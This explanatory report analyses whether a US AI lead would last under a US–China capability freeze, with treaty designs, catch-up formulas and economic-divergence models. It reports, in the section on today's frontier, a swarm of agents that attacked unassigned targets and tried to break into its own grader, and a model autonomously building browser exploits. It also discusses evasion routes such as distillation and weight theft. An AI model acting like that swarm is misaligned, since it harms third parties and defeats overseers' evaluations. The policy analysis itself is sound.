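# Whether a frozen AI lead below a capability ceiling confers lasting strategic advantage

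## What would a freeze hold in place, and at what level?

Most developers of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China, and the American developers are ahead. Since 2025, several research groups have proposed that the two governments stop AI development at an agreed level, mainly because the groups expect much more capable systems to escape human control. Such an agreement would set a capability ceiling, a level of AI capability that nobody may exceed. The frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, would stop advancing, perhaps for decades.

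Suppose one state is some months ahead when it signs a freeze agreement. The agreement stops it from pulling further ahead and stops its rival from overtaking it. What the leader keeps depends partly on the terms. Under a frozen gap, both sides must stop where they are, so the follower stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Under a common ceiling, the follower may advance to the leader's level but neither may pass it, so the leader keeps only what it manages to do with its lead before the follower catches up.

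The value of a lead also depends on the height of the ceiling. A few months' lead is probably worth little if both sides have only modest systems, but it might be worth a great deal if the systems can do the work of the best scientists and run in millions of copies.

### How a limit on computation stands in for a ceiling

Negotiators would struggle to write an enforceable limit on capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities. Testing a finished model comes too late if the aim is to prevent anyone from building it. Their draft treaty therefore restricts the amount of computation used in training, which inspectors can check beforehand.

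To train a model, a developer adjusts its internal parameters step by step until it performs well on large amounts of data. A training compute cap limits how many arithmetic operations the developer may use for this. These are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform up to 989 trillion of them per second, so a thousand H100s at full speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days.

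Computation is a reasonable stand-in for capability because models have generally become more capable as developers used more of it, and because the chips are hard to hide. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, so inspectors who want to stop training can concentrate on those factories and on large data centers. Under the Scher draft, anyone who owns more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, so a limit on cluster size helps to enforce a limit on the size of a training run.

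Capability can keep rising under a fixed cap on computation because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount. Let C be the cap, and let g be the factor by which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability each year. After t years, a run at the cap can achieve what would have required C × g^t at the start. Scher and colleagues estimate from historical trends that g is about 3. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow the equivalent of 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and 2.4 × 10^26 after five. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. At 60, the equivalent would grow 3,600-fold in two years, so the cap would hardly restrain anyone.

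Average rates of progress also obscure sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design on which current language models rest, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem (inference scaling), which a limit on training does not restrict. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a compute cap alone will not pause AI development, even if negotiators set it below what developers commonly use.

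For this reason the Scher draft pairs the cap with a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, and lets developers doing medium-sized training runs use only methods from an approved list. The draft suggests that governments could police the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. This looks like the weakest part of the design, because ideas are harder to detect than chips, which sit in buildings that draw a lot of power. How fast the capability ceiling rose under the cap would depend mostly on how well the research ban held.

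### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources so large that its holder could completely dominate the world. A state that would win most wars, or that is much richer than its neighbors, does not have such an advantage if its rivals can still refuse it something important.

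People who worry about such an advantage in AI usually expect it to come from AI systems that can do AI research themselves. Each generation would help build the next, and Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A developer that entered the loop slightly ahead might come out of it with superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, while its rivals still had ordinary AI. In that case a lead of a few months could be decisive, so the state that is behind has reason to fear it.

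A ceiling below the level at which the loop takes off would keep both sides from reaching superintelligence that way. The leader could not use its months-long lead to get there first, so the follower would not have to race or attack to prevent it. A state might still slowly build up an edge in output, weapons or espionage using the systems that the agreement lets everyone keep. Whether such an edge could ever become decisive is a harder question than whether superintelligence would be.

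A ceiling set now may no longer fall below the loop. In September 2026 the head of the American developer Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. If Amodei is right, a halt at today's frontier would leave both sides with systems that can already do part of the forbidden research. Barnett argues that restrictions aimed at human researchers lose much of their force at that point. Governments would then have to watch what people do with existing models as well as what new models they train, which is a much larger job.

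### Three possible heights

The Scher draft, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the lowest ceiling under discussion. The institute thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and exempt smaller runs from both requirements. Existing models would stay in use, but developers could give them no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control.

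This ceiling is below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so a new model could use at most a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's training computation. Scher and colleagues chose a low number on purpose, because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. The cap is less restrictive than it looks, however, because algorithms are improving threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-R1 within the cap by the spring of 2026, about fifteen months after its release.

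A present-level ceiling would stop development at today's frontier. Lifland (2026), a member of the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, argued for something close to this on December 1 in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a hard push for an international deal. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The proposed pause would come before any agreement with China. If China were bound to the same halt, the result would be a present-level ceiling. Its drafters would have to decide early whether "today's frontier" means the best models on public sale or the best ones inside the laboratories, which may be some way ahead.

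The highest ceiling is part of Plan A, which the same group published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. The AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, summarizes a scenario whose text he partly wrote. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them into data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. From the early 2030s they let developers train stronger systems under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the most gifted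 humans, and spend the following years using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Development toward superintelligence resumes around 2040, though Alexander treats that date as a convenience of the story and would wait until 2100 if the AIs of 2040 advised it.

Plan A sets a higher ceiling than the lower proposals, and explicitly a common one. All AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, so the American lead in models disappears by design. The ceiling limits how capable each system is but leaves room for a great many copies, which Alexander puts at millions to billions. A state with more data centers could presumably run more of these artificial experts than its rival, unless the agreement also divided up the chips.

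Amodei's proposal sounds similar to these but works differently. He wants the industry to "pace" the frontier, and writes that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take long enough over each model to make it safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had. Coordination among developers in democratic countries would come next, followed as far as possible by coordination with authoritarian governments. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing similarly, as moderating when AI above a given level of capability gets built. Under pacing, the leader advances more slowly, but the race in which it leads continues. Plan A has a paced period in the early 2030s, before its ceiling stops rising.

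### What today's frontier already allows

Results from the second half of 2026 suggest that a freeze at the present level would leave capable AI in place, although discussions of a freeze sometimes describe anything short of superintelligence as "below transformative". Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Working on its own, the model studied security patches that had not yet reached Firefox's more than 200 million users and worked out which flaws they repaired. GLM-5.3 is not a frontier model, so both sides would have at least this much capability under a present-level ceiling.

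Agents can also act in large groups, and not always as their owners intend. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had assigned them and tried to break into the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm, 6 to 12 months later, could take over much of the internet. A halt now would presumably prevent that more capable swarm but leave the existing one in place.

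The capability level is rising quickly, so the date of signing matters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of general capability in November, above the earlier trend for such models. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, stood at 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A freeze signed a month later might have held a noticeably higher level in place.

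This doesn't show that current systems can replace a skilled workforce. In October, Epoch tested whether AI could automate its own work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded "not yet". A ceiling at the present level would leave AI able to attack software cheaply and competently but not yet to do research dependably, and people will disagree about how close it is to doing so.

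### The size of the gap

Most measurements of the gap compare closed American models with Chinese "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best of the Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind. As of December 3, 2026, 93 days had passed since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis by Barry from October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in that field, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Finke, comparing the two countries' models in general, uses a lead of around seven months.

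Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This could be true in either country, so the real gap might be wider or narrower than these public figures show. The difference between open and closed models is also not quite the difference between China and the United States, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was itself 177 days behind the frontier on the same date. Any single figure also depends partly on when in the release cycle it was measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind only because time had passed.

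Scores on an index also leave out hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If two countries had equally good models but one had seven times as many chips, they would not be equals, because the one with more chips could run more copies. A ceiling on capability would not by itself close this hardware gap.

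The raw lead of three or seven months is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, a natural unit while both sides are advancing. Once the leader stops, the difference in what the systems can do matters instead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers one way to convert a time lag into a capability gap. Using data from METR, which measures how long a task, in hours of human work, an AI system can complete half the time, the report found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so that lag amounts to a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, meaning the leader's systems could handle tasks about 74% longer than the follower's.

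In Mozilla's analysis, the two kinds of model differed on tasks of roughly 8 to 12 hours, but either was adequate for shorter tasks. If a freeze had fixed that gap in place, the leader would have kept an advantage in long, difficult work and very little in the rest. How long that advantage lasted would depend on the follower's catch-up time, the number of months it needs to match a leader that has stopped advancing. Catch-up time can be shorter than the raw lead, because the follower can copy what the leader had to discover, or longer, if the follower is short of chips.

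## Would the gap stay frozen?

A follower can catch up only if the agreement lets it keep improving its AI, and agreements called "freezes" differ on this point. A leader six months ahead at signing might keep its lead for decades under one such agreement and lose it within about a year under another.

### Three kinds of freeze

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a frozen gap in which both countries stop their own capability research and stop adopting methods that would make their systems more capable. Inspectors would have to enforce a different limit for each country. The follower's lower limit would be hard to police, since its engineers would know that better systems exist and often roughly how to build them.

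Under a common ceiling such as Plan A's, inspectors would enforce a single limit, and the lead in models would last only until the follower reached it.

A third kind of agreement caps new training but leaves existing models in use. Everyone faces the same rule from then on, but the rule favors the leader, which can keep using models above the cap that it trained before the agreement. The follower may no longer train models that match them.

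The cap on new training would probably protect the lead better in practice than a frozen gap, though a frozen gap would protect it more completely in theory. The cap mainly restricts training, which inspectors can monitor. A frozen gap would also have to restrict which models the follower runs, and this is harder to monitor because running a model takes only a few chips. If the cap exempts existing models, the follower also doesn't have to sign an agreement that sets it a lower limit than its rival.

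### What the exemption is worth

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is an agreement of the third kind. It allows 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, which a thousand H100 chips running at full speed would complete in about 28 hours. A developer could adjust an old model within that limit but could hardly turn it into a next-generation one.

By the same team's count, as of mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for new models. The draft leaves these models in use partly because a ban would not work, since developers had already released the weights of many of them. Deleting the closed models would not reassure a rival either. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many machines and that the weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte, so nobody can prove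 that every copy is gone.

Suppose the leader's best closed model took 10^26 FLOP to train, a round number chosen for illustration. The follower would have to match it with a hundredth of the computation. If the treaty's ban on AI research held completely, the follower could never do this by training a new model. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the ban, it would need a little over four years. At the highest estimate of progress, sixtyfold a year, it would need about 13 or 14 months. The exemption would therefore protect the lead for anywhere from about a year to indefinitely, depending mostly on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

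It is a little surprising, then, that Scher and colleagues say their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They include this in a list of drawbacks in their introduction but don't argue for it. They may mean only that the United States would stop extending its lead. But several clauses of the draft would also weaken the advantages that produced that lead.

The most important of these clauses would give sales of AI chips between parties a presumption of approval, so China could probably buy the American chips that export controls now keep from it. But sales of the machines that make chips would need the consent of both governments, so the United States could still refuse. The draft would also ban research into better AI chips, a field in which American companies lead.

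Another clause would require developers to show the treaty's technical staff all their code and data, under supervision, before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Since such runs could use only techniques on the approved list, an American laboratory with a secret method would have to disclose it or leave it out of its larger new models. The United States would therefore keep its existing models but lose part of its advantage in chips and know-how.

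### Five ways up

A follower below the ceiling can improve by doing its own research, adopting published methods, downloading open weights, training on a rival's outputs, or stealing a rival's weights. All but the first are forms of spillover.

A country's **own research** depends heavily on how many chips it has and how it divides them. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put China only three to six months behind, although the United States had about five times the computing power, because both countries split their chips among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China concentrated its chips in one project, it could catch up or even take the lead. A common ceiling would still let China try this, without the risk that the leader would move further ahead in the meantime.

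China's own factories would not soon supply many of those chips. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *2028* argues that Chinese laboratories stay close partly by smuggling American chips and renting them abroad. It cites a prosecution over $2.5 billion of diverted servers, and press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia.

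Published methods spread in both directions between American and Chinese laboratories. *America First*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques now central to American models. A leader could stop publishing to protect its position, but some freeze proposals, such as Plan A, would make it publish more. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the evaluation group METR, strongly favors Plan A's openness for safety reasons and accepts that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. The American advantage in computing power would probably shrink too, since Plan A also regulates competition in computing power. Even the purely domestic rules that Lifland and colleagues suggest would have American companies devote perhaps a quarter of their computing power to safety research and publish the results and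 most of the code.

**Open weights** give the follower a finished model. Downloading American models probably does little for China's best laboratories at the moment, because China's best open-weight models are ahead of America's. That would change if an American company released a model close to its best.

Distillation means sending a stronger model many questions and training one's own model on the answers, which copies abilities without access to the weights. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and of using American models as assistants in their own research. A badly designed pause could make distillation easier. For example, the simplest measure listed by Lifland and colleagues is to make American companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. This would stop the companies from training, but they would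 also sell more of their models' output.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has a fairly strong safeguard against large-scale distillation. It counts generating training data as a training method, so any run above 10^22 FLOP could use it only if it were on the approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each such run in writing. Smaller runs need no approval. Sixteen H100s could do 10^22 operations in about a week, and it is unclear how much of a frontier model's ability a run of that size could copy. Anthropic thinks distillation needs some minimum amount of computing power to work well, but gives no figure.

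**Theft of weights** would give the follower the leader's whole model at once. A training limit does not prevent this, because the thief does not need to train anything. The follower would then lack only the chips to run many copies.

The three designs would treat these routes differently. No government has drafted a frozen-gap treaty, so the entries for it follow from the definition.

| Route | Frozen gap | Common ceiling | Cap on new training |
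|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | Forbidden | Open up to the ceiling | Forbidden for more capable general-purpose AI |
| Published methods | Forbidden to adopt | Open up to the ceiling | Older methods open, subject to an approved list for larger runs; new ones forbidden |
| Open weights | Forbidden above the follower's level, but hard to police | Open up to the ceiling | Open, with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training |
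| Distillation | Forbidden, but small runs are hard to detect | Open under the treaty, though companies may block it | Either side can veto runs above 10^22 FLOP |
| Theft of weights | Use forbidden, but hard to detect | Theft remains a crime, but the stolen model is within the ceiling | Outside the training limits |

### How much has copying narrowed the gap?

The gap has narrowed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says estimates have fallen from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. Others see a wider gap. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan put the top Chinese models "several months or more" behind, and Anthropic says at least several months.

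It's much harder to say how much of the narrowing came from distillation. Anthropic thinks that distillation and access to American chips both support Chinese AI, and that removing both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the lead is now about six months, removing both would add roughly 6 to 18 months. But this is the hope of a company that competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, and it doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of chips. Anthropic cites some support from Chinese sources, including an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a way to avoid building one's own supply of training data.

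Neither source measures how much Chinese developers depend on American models, and *America First* concedes that the case for dependence rests mostly on "a few interesting tweets". It proposes measuring the proportion of each new non-American model's ability that derives from the public abilities of American ones, which would help a great deal. Without that figure, the safest reading is that distillation has helped Chinese developers, probably a good deal, but that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it accounts for a fifth of their progress or most of it.

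Open release lets developers anywhere start from a model about three months behind the frontier, so it has narrowed the gap between the leaders and everyone else. There is less reason to think it has brought China closer to the United States, because the best open models are Chinese. It may also be becoming less important, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private.

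The more the follower's progress depends on copying the leader, the more a freeze would slow it, because a halted leader produces nothing new to copy. Lifland and colleagues expect that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. After a full halt, the follower could still copy what the leader already had, but it would have less left to gain each month.

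### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan turns this idea into a formula. Let G be the gap in capability between the two countries, on some index. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount, a, each month. Spillover closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. When the leader halts with the gap at G₀, the gap therefore shrinks at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Spillover is strong at first, when the leader has a lot to copy, and fades as the follower gets closer. Solving the equation gives the gap t months after the halt:

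G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when this reaches zero. Write u for δG₀/a, the ratio of spillover to own research at the moment of the halt. Setting G(t) to zero gives e^(−δt) = 1/(1+u), so the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1+u)/δ.

The raw lead comes from the period before the halt. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader, it was moving at a + δG₀, and at that speed it would have covered the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this raw lead leaves an expression in u alone:

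catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1+u) × ln(1+u)/u.

With no spillover the ratio is 1, and a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. The ratio rises as spillover becomes more important, even though more spillover always means a faster catch-up for a given gap and a given research effort. This is because the formula starts from a follower observed to be six months behind, and the more of its speed comes from copying, the weaker its own research must be. Near the end there is little left to copy, so the follower has to rely mostly on that weak research.

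If the raw lead is six months and the follower takes twelve months to catch up, the catch-up time is twice the lead, which requires u to be about 3.9. Spillover then supplies u/(1+u), or about 80%, of the follower's progress when the leader stops. The follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. If the leader could cut off all spillover on the day it stopped, the follower would need about 30 months to catch up at its own constant speed.

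These inputs are assumptions from a scenario. Gan takes the raw lead, 4 to 8 months, and the catch-up time, roughly 12 months, from the proposals by Lifland and colleagues, and says that the paper infers the spillover share from them without measuring it. The result is also sensitive to the raw lead. With the catch-up time held at 12 months, a raw lead of four months implies that spillover supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and a lead of eight months implies 58%. The 80% figure is not evidence that China depends on American AI, because the calculation assumes a slow catch-up and derives the dependence that would produce it.

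The formula is more useful in reverse, for calculating a catch-up time from a raw lead and a guess at the spillover share. The table does this for leads of three and seven months, the low and high ends of current estimates.

| Share of follower's progress from spillover | Catch-up time, three-month lead | Catch-up time, seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 50% | 4.2 months | 9.7 months |
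| 80% | 6.0 months | 14.1 months |
| 90% | 7.7 months | 17.9 months |

Even on the assumptions most favorable to the leader, the follower catches up in about a year and a half. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic, and think an American pause that China didn't join might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Twelve months may be too long an estimate. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up as computing power grows and as AI improves, Gan's fitted follower does its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. China has about 14% of the American total, going by the two countries' shares of AI computing capacity since 2022. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so China's own research would run at about 37% of the American pace, compared with 13% in the main example.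 Gan also models followers that have stronger research of their own but are still six months behind, and one at 37% would catch up in roughly eight months. This estimate assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to research, which nobody outside their laboratories can check.

The model also treats spillover as a smooth flow, but some forms of it happen suddenly. A theft of weights could close the gap overnight. So could the open release of a frontier model, if the follower had enough chips to run it. Distillation also may not fade quite as the equation assumes, because the halted leader's model remains on sale and the follower can keep querying it indefinitely.

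The leader can still lengthen the follower's catch-up time. In the full model, halving the rate of spillover raises it from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Better security would reduce spillover, and tighter chip controls would slow the follower's research. Total openness would work against the leader. In the simple formula, doubling δ in the six-month example cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. These figures all describe a halt at the start of a freeze, and in Gan's model the follower's catch-up time gets shorter as its computing power grows.

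### Would China settle for less than parity?

Under a common ceiling, the lead in models would probably disappear within about a year and a half. Keeping it longer would require one of the other two designs, which China would have to agree to.

Readers raised this question when the AI Futures Project announced Plan A. One argued that China would surely not accept a pause that kept its models a year behind America's, and would demand parity or at least the right to build up to it. The reader concluded that the United States would lose its whole lead by the end of the pause. Another reader imagined an immediate halt at the level of Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, and expected China to go on to develop an equivalent.

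The project replied that the lead would not be gone, though its answer was mostly about cheating. In the scenario, a secret Chinese project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them devoted to AI research, so the secret project would have about 0.5% of the research chips and would move very slowly. By 2040, lie detectors and better ways of verifying how AI chips are used would also make both governments very confident that no such project existed.

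This is a reasonable answer to the worry that China might secretly overtake the United States. It does not address the point about parity, because a follower allowed to reach the ceiling openly does not need to cheat to get there. Plan A in fact allows for parity, since its ceiling is shared. Under Plan A, the United States might keep its larger stock of chips, to the extent the agreement permits.

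The readers' argument seems right about a frozen gap. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, and a treaty that set a lower limit for China would be an easy example. China might accept a cap on new training more readily, because the text would treat both countries alike and let both keep their existing models. Chinese negotiators would still notice that the US models were more capable. They could ask to delay the cap by a few months, which might be long enough to close a gap of three to seven months.

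## Would the leader's economic gains compound?

Under a common ceiling, the follower's models would probably catch up within about a year and a half, but its economy might not. In the meantime, the leader could earn more from its better AI and invest the money in assets that keep producing returns after the models are equal. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI could lead to a second Great Divergence. The first came with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialized early grew several times richer than the rest and stayed richer for generations. If a lead of a few months in AI could start a similar divergence, it would be very valuable even to a country that later lost the lead.

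### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output. If AI lets every office do its paperwork in fewer hours, the economy becomes somewhat larger and then grows at its old rate. A growth effect raises the growth rate, so the benefit compounds. After thirty years, an economy that gained 5% once is still 5% ahead, while one that grew two percentage points faster each year is about 81% ahead.

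A fixed level of AI capability would mostly raise output without raising the long-run growth rate. Growth would be faster during the years firms needed to reorganize around the available models, then slow again. This adjustment could take a long time. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that even today's AI, frozen, would bring a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years. During the adjustment, it would be hard to tell whether the faster growth was temporary or permanent.

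For the gains to compound, the leader would have to reinvest them in something the ceiling doesn't limit, such as chips, power plants, robots, scientific research or market share. Ordinary investment compounds only weakly, because each additional machine adds less output than the one before. In a standard growth model where capital earns 30% of income, a 10% rise in the productivity of labor raises output by about 7% at once and by a total of 10% after firms have built the extra equipment, and then output stops rising. Returns to investment in AI might not diminish in the usual way, because a chip that runs an artificial worker adds labor as well as equipment.

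### A model of self-reinforcing leads

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report published in February by the American research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when such a process would continue unchecked. The title adapts Bostrom's term but changes its meaning. A decisive economic advantage is a state of competition in which feedback within the economy makes an early AI lead grow by itself, until the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter. It does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone. A country could have such an advantage while only slightly richer than its rival, because the definition concerns whether the gap is widening.

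The model follows two economies after the leader has had a head start of 3 to 24 months. It tracks a technology gap T (how productive each unit of labor is, human or artificial), an adoption gap D (how much AI labor the economy uses), a hardware gap H (chips, data centers and power) and an income gap Y. All four are logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. In slightly simplified notation, once the head start is over,

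dT/dt = βD − pT

dD/dt = γT − qD

dH/dt = μY − rH.

The terms with minus signs shrink the gaps, as the follower imitates the leader, buys chips and catches up in adoption. The other terms widen the gaps, because the leader learns to improve its technology as it uses AI more widely (β), better technology encourages wider use (γ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader has too few chips for the adoption it wants, a further term holds adoption back, and the leader learns only from the use its hardware can support. When investment responds quickly and chips are plentiful, the income gap is T + D.

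A lead can become self-reinforcing in three ways. First, if better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, p becomes negative and the technology gap grows on its own. Second, even without such self-improvement, the lead can grow through a "flywheel" in which use improves the technology and better technology brings more use. This happens if βγ > pq, meaning that the loop is stronger than the fading of both gaps. Third, when chips are scarce, the leader can reinvest its income in hardware. More hardware allows more use, which improves the technology and raises income again. With fast investment, the lead grows this way if βμ > p(r − μ).

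An example shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose the technology gap fades at 15% a year and the adoption gap at 20%, so pq is 0.03. If β and γ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows, but only at about 2.7% a year, so it would take about 26 years to double. For hardware reinvestment, if chip leads also fade at 20% and μ is 0.05, β would have to exceed 0.45. Nobody has measured β or γ for advanced AI, and Sytsma lets each take any value from 0 to 1.

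Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. In about 21% of the runs, the economies were heading back toward equality. In another 28%, the gaps were widening slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

The 51% shouldn't be read as a probability, because it depends on the range from which Sytsma drew p. About five-eighths of the values in that range are negative, so most runs had self-improving AI from the start. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached the 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without self-improving AI, 82 (about 5%) reached the gap, 80 of them because of hardware reinvestment. A shorter essay about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median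 time to the gap of about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 without.

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times richer. A strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only about 12% of those with it. Measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets prevented the gap in 19% and under 1% of these cases, respectively. Weak action taken early generally worked better than strong action taken late.

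### How much of this would survive a ceiling?

If the ceiling held, it would prevent the self-improvement present in 96% of the extreme outcomes. Sytsma's case for a negative p depends on estimates of how much automated AI research could speed up AI software, and the agreement would forbid that research.

It would also cut much of the learning that the other two routes depend on. In the flywheel, developers use what they learn from wide deployment to build better models. A leader at the ceiling can't build better models, but a follower below a common ceiling still can. If β is zero, the flywheel stops, and the leader's chip lead would have to grow through hardware reinvestment alone. Within Sytsma's ranges, the lead would at best hold steady, because reinvestment widens it by at most about 10% a year and it fades by at least about 10% a year.

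The leader's other advantages would still outlast its lead in models. In Sytsma's ranges, an adoption lead halves in roughly two to eight years and a hardware lead in about two to seven. If a rival caught up in models within a year, the leader could stay ahead in using them for much of the following decade.

In the frozen-gap case, the treaty would keep the technology gap, T, from fading. With T constant in the second equation, the adoption gap settles at γT/q. With mid-range values and plentiful chips, the income gap levels off at about 3.2 times the technology gap. If better models made the leader's labor 2% more productive, the leader would end up 6% to 7% richer and stay there, without the gain compounding.

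But T covers technology in general as well as AI, which seriously weakens the argument. A ceiling on AI wouldn't stop anyone from using permitted AI to discover drugs, improve batteries or redesign factories. The country that used more of it in its laboratories could keep widening its lead in other technologies, so β would be smaller than without a ceiling but not zero. How much smaller depends mainly on the height of the ceiling. If the ceiling were at the level of top human experts, AI could do a large share of a country's science. If it were at the present level, AI would contribute less, and people would still have to check much of its work.

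The ceiling's height also matters because the main model assumes that AI can do any job a person can, which fits an expert-level ceiling much better than a lower one. Sytsma also works through a version in which people remain necessary, where the feedback through adoption weakens as AI's part in production shrinks. For example, if a 10% increase in AI use raised the economy's effective labor by only 1%, this feedback would have about a tenth of its full strength. A self-reinforcing economic lead therefore looks unlikely at a low or present-level ceiling but is a real possibility at an expert-level one. Even then, it would come more from science and the number of chips than from a few months' lead in models.

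### An example with both kinds of freeze

The following arithmetic is purely illustrative and assumes a lead of seven months, the high end of current estimates. Under a common ceiling, suppose the follower gets the same AI seven months later and both economies then grow equally fast. The leader keeps only what it gained in those seven months. Under a frozen gap, suppose better models let the leader grow slightly faster for as long as the freeze lasts.

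| Freeze | Assumption | How far ahead the leader ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling | AI adds 2 points to yearly growth | About 1% |
| Common ceiling | Growth is 15% a year instead of 2% | About 7% |
| Common ceiling | Output doubles every year | About 50% |
| Frozen gap | Leader grows half a point faster | 5% after 10 years, 16% after 30 |
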